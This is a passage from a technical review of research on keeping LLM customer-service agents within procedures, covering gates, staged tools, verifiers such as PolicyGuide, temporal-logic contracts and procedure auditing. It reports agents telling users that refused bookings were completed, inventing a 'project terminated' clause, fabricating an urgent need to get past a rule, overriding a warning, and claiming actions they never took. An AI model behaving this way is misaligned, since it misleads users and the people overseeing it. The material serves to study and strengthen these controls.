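| Directive | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Enforcement | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

When the 235B model ran without reasoning, its largest gain came from replacing the checklist with an instruction. The checklist did not reliably outperform the transcript. Its advantage was not statistically significant in the 15-step test or for the smaller model, and when the task was a software release instead of purchasing, the checklist scored 0.44 and the transcript 0.48. On the software release task, the instruction scored 0.78 and enforcement 0.93.

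Enforcement scores high partly because of the test's design. A trivial program that tries to book every request, whatever its status, would score 0.99 behind the same gate. The score also doesn't measure what the user reads. In one set of tests with the smaller model, 70 of 86 refused bookings appeared in the reply as completed. Reporting the refusal to the model within the same turn, before the user saw the reply, removed all of these false reports and left success unchanged.

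The booking format exaggerates some of the differences. A model can decline a cancelled step and still quote the step's booking line in the refusal, which strict scoring counts as carrying out the step. When Zhang and colleagues treated such lines as quotations, the four ten-step scores became 0.50, 0.79, 0.90 and 0.98. The directive's lead over the checklist shrank from 29 points to 11, and enforcement's lead over the directive was no longer significant.

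A version with real tools avoids this ambiguity, because the model has to make a tool call to carry out a step. In that version, the 235B model scored 0.34, 0.62, 0.96 and 0.98 over 50 conversations per condition, so the advantage of an instruction over a checklist looks real. The test provides no evidence that refusals help, because the gate never refused a call from this model.

### Why the model repeats a finished step

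At turn 15 of one ten-step conversation, the agent obtains the insurance certificate for a delivery and books it as RC-4808/#W1941. At turn 20, the user asks it to sort out the delivery insurance and gives a new work-order number, #W7375. Under the plan, the agent performs each step once and should only confirm a finished step unless the user explicitly orders a redo.

With the transcript alone, the agent books the certificate again. With the checklist, it notes that the step is "already marked DONE in the checklist" but still books the certificate again. In the directive condition, it replies that it completed the work under the original order and that nothing more is needed. In the enforcement condition, the agent also cites the old receipt, so the gate has nothing to refuse. At turn 37, the user reports a problem with the certificate and orders a redo, so a second booking is now correct.

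To find the cause, the team replayed 248 such turns from the transcript condition, changing one thing at a time. The 235B model repeated the finished step in 21% of replies. Adding the checklist to the user's message lowered this to 10%, and adding the instruction lowered it to 1%. Both were less effective in the system prompt, where the checklist had no effect and the instruction lowered the rate only to 9%.

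In 42 of the 52 repeats that the researchers examined, the model never mentioned that the step was already done. It checked the prerequisites, found them complete and made the booking. It treated a new request as a new order, and checked that the step was allowed without checking whether it was still needed.

The model relied heavily on its own earlier booking line. The repeat rate rose to 36% when the researchers rewrote that reply as ordinary prose, and to 79% when they deleted it. This may be why an agent that kept its own status list scored 0.70 on strict success, compared with 0.55 with the always-accurate checklist. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down a status constrains a model more strongly than reading one. The evidence for that is thin, because the scores are 0.81 and 0.79 when quoted booking lines are not counted as failures.

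Reasoning reduced the repeats, but only when the plan included the rule to perform each step once. With an earlier plan that lacked this rule, the 235B model scored 0.27 on the transcript without reasoning and 0.29 with it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, completed 16 of 32 conversations with reasoning when the rule was missing and all 32 when it was included. That perfect result left no failures for a gate to prevent, although with only 32 conversations the true success rate could be as low as about 89%.

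With reasoning, the 235B model showed no significant difference between the directive and enforcement at any plan length. Reasoning also brought new mistakes that a gate cannot correct by refusing actions. The model sometimes declined steps the program had told it to carry out, and in nine cases it cited a "project terminated" clause that did not exist.

### A gate can refuse an action but cannot make the model act

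Computer security has a formal account of this limit. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that no bad thing ever happens. Any violation of a safety property is already beyond repair after a finite number of steps. If Γ is the set of acceptable runs and a run s is not in Γ, there must be some point i at which

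the first i steps of s, followed by any continuation at all, are not in Γ.

"Never approve a loan before the risk assessment" is a safety property, since a breach can't be undone later. "Every eligible applicant eventually gets a decision" is not, because any unfinished conversation could still end in a decision. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, because a missed deadline is a final breach. But stopping the agent just before the deadline would still not produce a decision.

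*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) distinguishes monitors by what they can do to a program's actions. Some can only halt the program. Others can suppress an action and let the program continue, insert an action of their own, or do both. The enforcement gate suppresses actions. The paper also sets two requirements for a good monitor. Soundness means that everything the monitor lets through obeys the rule, and transparency means that the monitor preserves the meaning of behaviour that already obeyed the rule. A gate that refused every loan would be sound but not transparent, because it would also block loans that obeyed the rule.

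A monitor that can insert actions could in principle supply a missing step. For example, ordinary code can run a credit check if it has the applicant's details. But as Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor cannot insert an action that depends on data it cannot produce, such as a password. In a conversation, the missing data is often the customer's answer to a question that someone still has to ask.

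The errors that remained under enforcement fit this account. Zhang and colleagues counted 68 omissions in 1,280 conversations with the 235B model. In 35 of the omissions, the machine had wrongly marked an available step as blocked, in 17 the model declined to act, and in 16 it wrote a wrong code or work-order number.

The paper's description of enforcement as needing no obedience from the model is true of preventing forbidden bookings but not of finishing the task. When the team moved the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt and left the gate in place, strict success in the ten-step test fell from 0.98 to 0.66. For the smaller model, it fell from 0.97 to 0.26 in the 15-step test. The gate still refused forbidden bookings, but the model no longer reliably made the right ones. The high scores for enforcement therefore depend on clear instructions as well as the gate's refusals.

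### Errors in the record and in matching requests to steps

The models extracted at least 99.5% of the original plan's prerequisite lists correctly. They were less accurate with changes halfway through. When a cancellation altered the prerequisites of other steps, the models made the right updates in 81 to 98% of conversations, depending on the test. These mistakes had little effect on the results, because many concerned steps that were never in question. Giving the gate an error-free machine fixed at most two of 128 conversations.

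The team corrupted the gate's record at random to see how much error the gate could tolerate. An average of 0.8 errors per conversation lowered strict success from 0.98 to 0.72, and an average of two lowered it to 0.41. Among conversations with a single error, all 12 with a step falsely marked as done failed, compared with 7 of the 14 that lost a "done" mark and none of the 16 that lost a prerequisite.

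A step falsely marked "done" does the most harm because the program then instructs the model not to repeat it, the model follows the instruction, and the step never happens. Rebuilding the list of finished steps from the accepted receipts would have restored the correct decision in 409 of 417 affected cases. A simple check of the extracted machine also flagged every conversation in which a wrongly blocked step led to an omission. The check looked for missing codes, circular prerequisites, and cancelled steps that other steps still required.

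Matching is the weaker part. The main tests used the generator's standard wording, which the matcher handled almost perfectly. When another model rephrased the requests, the matcher's accuracy fell only to about 97.6%, but strict success fell from 1.00 to 0.78 under enforcement and from 0.92 to 0.58 under the directive. The transcript and checklist conditions, which use no matcher, showed no significant change.

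Nearly all the damage came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition". As in the routing problem described in the previous section, the matcher assigned it to the wrong step, in this case a neighbour of the main equipment order. The program then gave the model a message that the step was blocked or already done, and the model followed it. Given only the transcript, the same model interpreted the phrase correctly.

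The gate did not reduce bookings on vague requests. When the user named two available steps without choosing between them, the agent should have asked which one they meant. It made a booking in 32 of 111 such cases with the gate, compared with 31 with the transcript alone, because the gate permitted either step.

### Real tools and airline rules

When the smaller model had real tools, it could also get past the gate by completing a blocked step's missing prerequisites. It sometimes did this without being asked when a user requested a blocked step, then carried out the step. The gate allowed each call because each was permitted when it was made. Enforcement scored 0.88, the same as the directive, while a stricter gate that allowed only the requested step scored 0.96. The higher score counts as an improvement because the plan told the agent to act only on request.

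Zhang and colleagues also ran an outside test on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to the τ-bench test of customer-service agents. The booking system in these tasks does not check the airline's cancellation rules. The team had a model turn the written policy into 16 rules, and a program checked every change to a booking against them. The 235B model's success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.54, and the share of conversations with a wrong change to the database fell from 54% to 35%.

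Showing the model which rules applied, instead of enforcing them, gave a success rate of 0.52, and warning it once but letting it repeat the call gave 0.49. The test was too small to distinguish either rate from the gate's 0.54. The versions differed more clearly in how many rule-breaking changes went through over 100 conversations: 26 with no help, 4 when the model saw the rules, 8 after a warning and none with the gate. In one conversation, the model overrode the warning because the simulated customer said a colleague had promised the cancellation, and it described this as a goodwill gesture.

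The gate made no clear difference to the 35B model, which scored 0.73 without it and 0.755 with it. This model rarely attempted actions that broke a rule. Its mistakes were mostly wrong flights, payments or passenger details in changes that the policy allowed, and an eligibility check cannot catch those.

The team refined the rules against the benchmark's reference solutions, and the final set blocked none of the 49 correct changes in those solutions. A new set extracted from the same policy document without that refinement would have blocked 10 of them.

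### PM-Bench: when acting depends on interpretation

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests prospective memory (remembering to do something at the right later moment). The agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps with 81 scored tasks, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens. At each step, it picks the tasks that are due from a menu that also contains distractors. Some cues appear in the story, but the agent has to look up others, including the time.

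The score, Set-F1, penalises missed tasks and wrong selections equally:

Set-F1 = 2 × correct selections ÷ (all selections + all due tasks).

The main difficulty in tasks like these is acting on information unprompted, rather than keeping it. According to *TriggerBench* (2026), models retrieve a fact from 100,000 tokens of text almost perfectly when asked, but are much worse at acting on it without a prompt. Reminding them more often does not necessarily help. In Liu and Gabriel's tests, a reminder every 30 simulated minutes raised the number of wrong selections from 199 to 489 across eight models, and the average score fell from 60.0% to 57.8%.

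Zhang and colleagues gave their models a record of each task with its cue and status. They tested two gates. One blocked the selection of a task unless the matcher judged that the task's cue had appeared, and the other blocked only tasks recorded as done or cancelled.

| Condition | Set-F1, 235B | Set-F1, 35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Checklist | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directive | 0.71 | 0.72 |
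| Gate based on the matcher's judgement | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gate based on recorded status | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The checklist had been of little use in the purchasing tests, but here it was the best or joint best condition. It showed the model what each task was waiting for, and false alarms with the 235B model fell from about eight per run to one. Under the directive, the same model missed fewer tasks but also acted on the matcher's wrong announcements. With the 35B model, the matcher recognised only 37% of due tasks, so the gate that relied on it blocked about 22 selections per run, 17 of them correct.

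Suppressing actions can still work here if it is based on good judgement. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores each intention with the messages that support it, and judges separately at each new event whether to act, look something up or wait. A review can then block an action that the evidence does not support, and one-off intentions disappear from the record once the agent has acted on them. On PM-Bench, this raised GPT-4o's score from 0.48 to 0.70 and lowered its false alarms from 0.24 to 0.06 per step. Scores for two Claude models rose too, but those versions also learned from the benchmark's feedback after each simulated day.

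### When enforcement pays

A simple calculation accounts for the airline results. Let s be the success rate without a gate, and c the share of conversations that fail because of an action the record can identify as forbidden. If the gate rescues a fraction r of those failures and spoils a fraction h of the conversations that would have succeeded, the success rate changes by

c × r − s × h.

Enforcement raises success only if c × r is larger than s × h. For the 235B model on the airline tasks, c was 24%, so a gain of 15 points means the gate rescued a little under two thirds of those conversations, assuming it spoiled none. For the 35B model, c was only 3.5% and s was 73%, so even a gate that rescued every one of those failures would do net harm if it spoiled one good conversation in 20.

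On PM-Bench, refusing selections raises Set-F1 only if the share of mistaken refusals is less than half the current score. This follows from the formula for Set-F1, because every refusal removes one selection and a mistaken refusal also removes a correct one. Starting from the directive's score of about 0.72, a gate can improve Set-F1 only if fewer than about 36% of its refusals are mistaken. The actual shares were 44% and 78% for the gates based on judgement and 49% and 62% for those based on recorded status. The threshold is approximate, because an agent can sometimes repeat a refused selection in time, but it is consistent with the finding that no gate beat the directive by more than a tiny margin.

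Both calculations treat all errors as equally bad. If paying the wrong person costs a bank 20 times as much as delaying a legitimate payment, a gate can delay up to 20 legitimate payments for each wrong one it stops without doing more harm than good. When delay is the greater danger, as with a reminder to take asthma medication, the gate has to be right far more often.

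## Limiting what an agent may do at each stage

A gate deals with forbidden calls one at a time, and each mistaken refusal delays a legitimate customer. A staged design can prevent the model from attempting many forbidden calls by giving it only the tools that its current stage needs.

### Stage permissions in the loan application

For the five-step loan application described earlier, a lender could assign the tools like this.

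| Stage | Tool available to the model | Result that unlocks the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Verify identity | Identity status "valid" |
| Credit check | Fetch credit report | A report for this applicant |
| Financial assessment | Assess income and debts | A financial status of "Good", "Fair" or "Poor" |
| Risk assessment | Assess risk | Risk level "acceptable" |
| Decision | Record the decision | None, as the application ends here |

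Suppose the model tries to record an approval during the credit check. If the program has left the approval tool out of the model's list, the model cannot call it. If the tool is on the list, the program can refuse the call and return an error. It can also tell the model which step is missing, either along with a refusal or as a warning that the model may ignore.

Leaving the tool out of the prompt prevents most attempts to use it too early and keeps the prompt short. But the model then can't plan for that tool, so it may tell a customer that something is impossible when it is only too early.

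The program still has to check incoming calls, because models sometimes call tools they don't have. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, put a checking program between five Qwen models and the tools of τ²-bench. It stopped 1,702 calls, of which 551 did not fit the agent's list of tools. Nearly all of those came from telecom agents trying to operate the customer's phone directly, probably because their support manual describes what the customer should do on it. The models had at most 27 billion parameters, and larger ones may make this mistake less often.

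Unlocking the next stage needs its own check. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes one in a system that develops trading strategies. The model can propose moving to another stage, but the program changes the stage only after a separate guard confirms that the route is allowed and that the evidence the next stage requires exists. In the loan application, such a guard would look for the credit report itself, much as the purchasing tests required a receipt.

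### Why a check on the final action comes too late

Many systems check only the calls that change something, such as a refund or a new booking. Suppose a lender needs the applicant's consent before it fetches a credit report, but the agent fetches the report first and asks afterwards. When the agent records the approval, the file contains a consent, a report and an acceptable risk level, so a checklist applied then would pass. A check that also covered the order of the steps could refuse the loan, but it couldn't undo the credit search.

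*PolicyGuide* turns this into a formal condition, which it calls intervention coverage. Let P be the set of partial conversations that the agent can still complete in line with the procedure. A first deviation is a pair (τ, e), where τ is a partial conversation in P, e is the agent's next action, and τ followed by e is no longer in P. Let D be the set of first deviations that can occur, and let C be those for which the verifier runs after τ and before e takes effect. If the verifier is always right and the agent cannot override it, every conversation stays within the procedure if and only if

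C = D.

If C includes every deviation, the verifier stops each one before it happens, but if C omits one, some conversation can reach it unchecked. Checking later doesn't help because once a conversation leaves P, no continuation can bring it back, just as a breach of one of Schneider's safety properties is permanent.

The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, but it shows where checks are needed. A guard on account-changing calls is enough only if every first deviation is an account-changing call. The first deviation is a lookup in the consent example, and it can be an instruction to the customer in τ²-bench's telecom tasks. Many of the repairs in those tasks happen on the customer's phone, so the agent has to diagnose the fault, tell the customer what to change, and test again. Some of the tasks need no account-changing call by the agent, so the guard would have nothing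 to check.

### How PolicyGuide follows a conversation

PolicyGuide compiles the written policy into a graph before any conversation starts. A language model drafts the graph in several stages, and software checks it for problems such as unreachable nodes and invalid tool names. The researchers also compared each graph with the policy by hand but did not edit the graphs. The telecom graph has 127 nodes. Each node specifies who should act, what they should do and what would show that they have done it. Tools that change an account have their own authorisation nodes, placed after all their prerequisites.

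Before the agent answers a customer's message, a verifier (another call to a language model) reads the policy, the graph, the conversation and the recorded position of each open request in the graph. It moves forward from each position, judging whether the conversation meets the condition at each node. A customer's words are enough to establish a choice or consent, but facts and eligibility need a tool result. The verifier stops at the first unmet condition and sends the agent an instruction for that step.

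For example, a customer asks for a seat on a particular flight from New York to Los Angeles, and the agent goes straight to the booking tool. The verifier goes back to the first unmet step and directs the agent to ask for the customer's ID. On later turns it directs the agent to load the customer's profile, collect the trip details, search for the flight, work out payment and baggage, and ask the customer to confirm a summary. The verifier authorises the booking only after all these steps.

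Ordinary code stores the positions between turns. It rejects any position that isn't in the graph and any authorisation for a tool that doesn't exist. The record therefore doesn't depend on the agent's memory, but a model still makes the judgements it contains.

The gate is advisory. It intercepts the first unauthorised account-changing call after each customer message and runs the verifier again to correct the agent. It then turns off until the customer's next message, so the agent can make the change by repeating the call. This avoids endless refusals when the verifier is wrong, but it means forbidden changes can still happen.

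The verifier's schedule doesn't meet the paper's own condition for complete coverage either, because an agent can make several lookups or send an instruction between two customer messages without a new check. In an audit of 160 guided telecom conversations, 18 failed to reach the right outcome. In eight of them, the agent said the customer needed a transfer to a person but never made the transfer, and no check ran in time to catch the omission. In the other ten, the verifier ordered a transfer although the policy offered a repair.

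### Results on airline, retail and telecom tasks

The main test used GPT 5.4, released in March 2026, as both agent and verifier, with four attempts at each task. The comparison included PolicyGuard, an earlier system from the same team. PolicyGuard reads the whole conversation but checks only calls that change an account.

| System | Airline pass^1 | Airline pass^4 | Retail pass^1 | Retail pass^4 | Telecom pass^1 | Telecom pass^4 |
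|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.640 | 0.460 | 0.800 | 0.596 | 0.384 | 0.193 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.710 | 0.580 | 0.800 | 0.605 | 0.406 | 0.202 |
| PolicyGuide | 0.775 | 0.620 | 0.809 | 0.614 | 0.866 | 0.614 |

Average pass^4 across the three domains rose from 0.42 to 0.62. Most of the increase came from telecom, where the number of tasks completed in all four attempts rose from 22 to 70 out of 114. In retail it rose from 68 to 70, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

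The researchers attribute this pattern to the structure of the policies. They classified every requirement by hand and counted those that must follow the outcome of another required action. In telecom, 27 of 50 requirements are of this kind, compared with 2 of 43 in airline and 1 of 28 in retail. Before changing an order, a retail agent has to confirm that it is still pending, that the new item is available and that the customer agrees. The agent can confirm these in any sequence, so a check at the time of the change can cover all three.

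PolicyGuard's scores support this explanation. Checking only the account-changing calls produced most of the improvement on airline tasks and almost none in telecom. But three domains are too few to establish a general rule, and the telecom agent started from a much lower score.

The retail figures also illustrate the earlier point that pass^4 depends on how failures are spread across tasks. If the agent had succeeded in 80% of its attempts at every task, pass^4 would have been 0.800^4, or about 0.41. The agent alone scored 0.596 because it completed 68 tasks every time and succeeded in only about half of its attempts at the other 46.

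The agent sometimes reached the right outcome without following the required procedure. For a subset of 40 telecom tasks, two of the researchers independently worked out the required order of events and then agreed on a final version. In 160 attempts per setup, the agent got both the outcome and the order right 28 times on its own, 21 times with PolicyGuard and 90 times with PolicyGuide. In another 52 attempts with PolicyGuide, it reached the right outcome but broke the required order.

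The verifier added between $0.34 and $0.56 to the cost of each conversation and made the simulated conversations take about five and a half times as long. A typical retail task took 194 seconds instead of 35. That delay could be acceptable in a written exchange but would be hard to accept on the telephone.

### Separating the graph from the verifier

PolicyGuide adds a graph and an outside verifier, so the researchers tested each without the other. One version put the graph in the agent's prompt and removed the verifier, the stored positions and the gate. Another kept the verifier but gave it the policy as plain text instead of a graph. The table gives pass^4 on all 50 airline tasks and on 40-task subsets of the other domains, so some baselines differ from those above.

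| Version | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.460 | 0.575 | 0.250 |
| Graph in the agent's own prompt | 0.480 | 0.350 | 0.325 |
| Verifier with plain policy text | 0.520 | 0.575 | 0.350 |
| Verifier with graph | 0.620 | 0.725 | 0.675 |

In retail, adding the graph to the agent's prompt lowered the score from 0.575 to 0.350, or from 23 tasks to 14. The paper doesn't establish why, but one plausible reason is that the retail policy requires hardly any steps in a set order, while the graph spreads it over 104 nodes that the agent has to navigate as it talks to the customer. In telecom, the agent did use the graph, but this didn't help it solve more problems. Successful outcomes went from 79 to 78 out of 160, while the number that also followed the required order rose from 28 to 63.

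The version with plain policy text is the most informative control because it tests whether the verifier's extra model calls, several per conversation, could explain the whole improvement. With the same verifier model and schedule but no graph, telecom reached only 0.350, so the graph and the stored position in it account for most of the telecom gain. The evidence is weaker in retail, because the full system gained six tasks on this subset but only two on the complete set of 114.

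FlowAgent, an existing workflow system, also scored 0.350 on the telecom subset. The researchers converted the same graph into FlowAgent's format and kept its own controls, which check that the agent has already made the calls a tool call depends on and block duplicate calls. In FlowAgent, as in the version without a verifier, the agent has to work out which step of the procedure it has reached.

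The airline graph, which GPT 5.4 wrote, also improved results for other agents. Pass^4 rose from 0.48 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.72 to 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. PolicyGuard also brought Claude to 0.78, so tracking the whole workflow gave that model no further advantage.

### Rules about order without a single current stage

A program can also enforce the order of actions without assigning the conversation to a stage. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write each requirement as a separate rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. "Check the policy before any refund" becomes

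(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund.

The symbol ¬ means "not", U means "until", ∨ means "or" and G means "always". The rule holds if the agent makes no refund until it has checked the policy, or if it never makes a refund.

A contract combines such a guarantee with an assumption about the agent's surroundings, for example that the policy service returns valid information. The program keeps a small state machine for each contract and updates it after every call. Before allowing a call, the program checks whether it would make the guarantee impossible to satisfy. If so, the program refuses the call and leaves the state unchanged. The agent may otherwise take the steps in any order, which suits procedures with many separate conditions and few fixed sequences.

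Xiao and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent on SOPBench, a benchmark with seven customer-service domains, including banking, healthcare and hotels. The organisation's procedure permits some requests and forbids others. Success is the share of permitted requests that the agent completes, and safety is the share of forbidden requests that it blocks.

| Condition | Mean success | Mean safety | Healthcare success |
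|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | 90% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 52% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 20% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 83% |

The rise in safety from 32% to 98% overstates the effect of contracts, because the agent in the 32% condition had never seen the procedure. Putting the procedure in the prompt was enough to raise safety to 94%. The larger benefit of contracts was that the agent kept serving customers who were entitled to what they asked for. With the procedure in its prompt, the agent turned many of them away, and this got worse as the number of rules grew. Its success rate fell from 87% on tasks with one or two constraints to 18% on tasks with ten or more. With contracts, the success rate never fell below 77%.

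Safety depended much more on the model when the rules were only in the prompt. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted agent's safety fell to 45%, while contracts kept safety at 98%. However, success with contracts fell from 90% to 68%, so the weaker agent completed fewer permitted requests.

The test favours contracts because the researchers built them from the benchmark's own structured rules. A company starting from an ordinary policy document would probably introduce errors into its contracts, like those in the airline rules that Zhang and colleagues extracted without refinement.

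In healthcare, success fell from 90% without the procedure to 83% with contracts. The failed requests were still possible under the contracts, and the agent was free to try again after a refusal, but it didn't.

### What agents do after a refusal

Other agents repeat the refused call. Sankar and colleagues compared refusal messages containing only a notice that the call did not run with messages that also included the broken rule and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. They ran 278 tasks with each of the five Qwen models.

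| Measure | No gate | Bare refusal | Refusal with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct refused actions | – | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions later completed properly | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Explaining the refusal reduced repetition and helped agents supply what was missing, but over 90% of refused actions still never went through. Some of these actions should be blocked, because the policy forbids them altogether. Refusing without an explanation significantly lowered task success compared with no gate. With the explanation, the drop was small enough to be due to chance, but so was the difference between the two kinds of refusal. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which also tested airline and retail tasks, reports that enforcement preserved success on tasks where the gate had refused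 at least one action.

A message can also give the agent the exact call to make next. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a travel manual that requires a distance check before any booking. If the agent tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago before checking the distance, the program quotes the rule and supplies the distance check with both cities filled in. It also stops the agent from declaring the task finished while a required step is outstanding. This helps prevent omissions, although the agent still has to make the missing call.

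The wording of a refusal can affect what the agent does next. In one test by Anand and colleagues, a user wants business class on a short flight, which the manual allows only for an urgent business need. When the booking tool rejected the request and cited this condition, agents without a guard often made up an urgent need and tried again. A rule-based guard that blocked business class without suggesting an alternative left some runs with no flight booked. Anand and colleagues instead have the program return the same booking with the class changed to economy, which gives the agent a permitted action and no condition to falsely claim it meets.

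The same team also tested a stricter form of removing tools. While the model is writing, their program can set the probability of a forbidden tool's name to zero and raise that of a useful one. They compared this masking plus written advice with written advice alone, measuring pass^5 on the banking and healthcare tasks of SOPBench, which they call by an earlier name, AgentOrca.

| Model | Banking: no guard | Banking: advice | Banking: masking | Healthcare: no guard | Healthcare: advice | Healthcare: masking |
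|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0% | 76% | 43% | 0% | 85% | 59% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 80% | 63% | 23% | 92% | 79% |
| Qwen3.6 | 82% | 90% | 84% | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 | 33% | 80% | 67% | 15% | 82% | 74% |

Masking scored lower than advice alone in all eight comparisons. This may be partly because a model that can't attempt a forbidden call doesn't receive the explanation that comes with a refusal. Altering the model's output can also disturb the format of its calls. On another benchmark, however, Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to act on written advice and did better with masking, so masking may suit models that follow written instructions poorly.

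These agents worked from a written task and had no customer to talk to, and Anand and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for conversations with people. When a customer's consent is missing, the most useful advice to the agent is which question to ask.

A system also needs a rule for handling repeated refusals. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested seven models on procedures built from simple arithmetic tools. In one setting, the program blocked a wrong call and warned the model, but allowed the call if the model repeated it. In another, the program ended the run after three violations of the same rule. The score was the weighted share of the procedure's rules that the model obeyed.

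Warnings improved the scores of five models, and models rarely retried a blocked call. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 0.596 to 0.867 with warnings but fell to 0.530 when repeated violations ended the run. Ending the run gave three models their lowest score of the three settings, since a stopped agent can't correct its mistake. But it gave Qwen3.5-397B its highest score, so no single policy suited every model.

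*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a compromise in which the agent gets corrective feedback and a limited number of retries after an invalid call. If the call is still invalid, the program blocks it permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full conversation and all the earlier feedback. The choice between stopping and handing over to a person matters most in the middle of a transaction. Elkoussy and Perez warn that halting a procedure halfway can leave a system in an inconsistent state, for example if the program refuses a customer's new booking after the agent has cancelled the old one.

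## Recording whether the procedure was carried out

An auditor reviewing an agent's loan decision has three separate questions: whether the decision was right, whether the required checks ran, and whether the lender could have known beforehand which route the agent would take.

An agent can make the right decision and still skip a required check, for example by approving a creditworthy applicant without fetching a credit report. If it skips the report every time, its behavior is also predictable, so neither correct decisions nor predictable behavior shows that the procedure was followed. Gates can prevent some omissions, but the lender still needs evidence afterwards that the checks took place.

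### Correct outcomes from broken procedures

*BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. The agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke a procedural rule in 254 of those. The most common fault, in 164 runs, was acting without the necessary permission. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases, at 81.6%, but it broke a rule in 36% of those. Across all models, the share of completed runs with a broken rule rose from 11% in the easiest scenarios to 45% in the hardest.

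*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) rechecked three models' successful runs on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. GPT-5, acting as judge, looked for six faults: forbidden actions, false statements about policy, false statements about data, claims of actions the agent had not taken, ignored preferences and unanswered questions. It found at least one fault in 27% to 78% of the successful runs, depending on the model and domain. GPT-5's own pass^4 on retail tasks fell from 0.58 to 0.24 when only runs without any of these faults counted as successes. The researchers read all 131 of the airline runs that the judge had flagged and agreed with it on about 94% of them.

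Such figures depend on what counts as a fault. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for violations in τ²-bench runs with perfect scores. In 449 of the 723 instances, Claude wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid but few customers would mind. In 11 others, the agent worked out a total in its reply, such as $248 + $259 = $507, instead of calling the required calculator. This sum is correct, but the agent skipped the step meant to guarantee that.

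### One procedure, given whole or step by step

In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) tested whether delivering a procedure in steps makes agents carry it out. They used *SOP-Bench*, Amazon's benchmark of office procedures. Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) built it by having a language model draft each procedure with its data, tools and test cases, and having people check the results. They then added irrelevant background and near-duplicate tools to imitate real company documents. The benchmark began with ten domains and now has 14, including patient intake and classifying dangerous goods.

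Schabert and Peters first rewrote every procedure in the style of internet standards, where "MUST" marks a requirement and "SHOULD" a recommendation. The new versions also name the tool for each step and give exact thresholds for decisions. They excluded one faulty domain and ran 15,475 trials on the other 13, using four open-weight models: the small Ministral 3 8B, the much larger DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5, and Kimi K2.5, which they rank as the most capable.

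In one condition, the model had the complete procedure in its system prompt. In the other, a server held the procedure and released one step at a time, sending the next step after the model returned a structured report of what it had done. These reports are weaker proof than the receipts in the purchasing tests because the model writes them itself.

To measure whether the agent followed the procedure, the researchers compared the tools it called with the tools they expected for the task:

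coverage = expected tools called ÷ expected tools.

A run is adherent if its coverage is at least 0.5, and process adherence is the share of runs that are. Grounded success is the share of all runs that are both adherent and correct. A correct answer from a run below the threshold is an ungrounded answer, so

overall success = grounded success + ungrounded answers.

Path consistency, which addresses the auditor's third question, is the share of adherent runs in a domain that called tools in the most common sequence.

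The table covers 12 domains and omits video annotation, because that procedure branches too widely for the adherence measure. Each cell gives the result with the whole procedure, then the result step by step.

| Model | Process adherence | Ungrounded answers | Path consistency | Grounded success | Change in overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 4.5% → 0.3% | 53% → 58% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points |
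| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 3.1% → 0.2% | 65% → 78% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 2.1% → 0.2% | 70% → 77% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 2.3% → 0.2% | 74% → 79% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Adherence rose for every model, and ungrounded answers almost vanished. The effect on accuracy varied by model. Ministral's grounded success rose by 6.5 points, but its overall success rose by only 2.3, which could be due to chance. The other 4.2 points of the rise in grounded success came from the fall in ungrounded answers, so the main change was in how the model reached its answers rather than in how many it got right.

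Overall success fell slightly for the three larger models, and each drop was statistically significant. The disappearance of ungrounded answers accounts for all of DeepSeek's drop and more than half of Kimi's, but less than half of GLM's. GLM was the only model whose grounded success fell by a statistically significant amount. That result is fragile, because GLM's grounded success fell 2.9 points when averaged over trials but rose 0.8 points when averaged over domains.

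Giving models one step at a time helped most where they had been ignoring the procedure. In spoofed-traffic detection, DeepSeek's grounded success rose from 9% to 68%. It did the most harm in video classification, where the four models lost 21.6 points on average. That procedure branches, and a model given one step at a time doesn't have the later steps that show where a branch leads. Unlike the orchestrator in the loan application, the server does not use tool results to choose the next step, so this loss may come more from the simple form of delivery than from the use of stages.

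### Business verification without the checks

The gap between right answers and completed procedures was largest in the "know your business" domain, where the agent verifies a company. Each model attempted 90 tasks in each condition.
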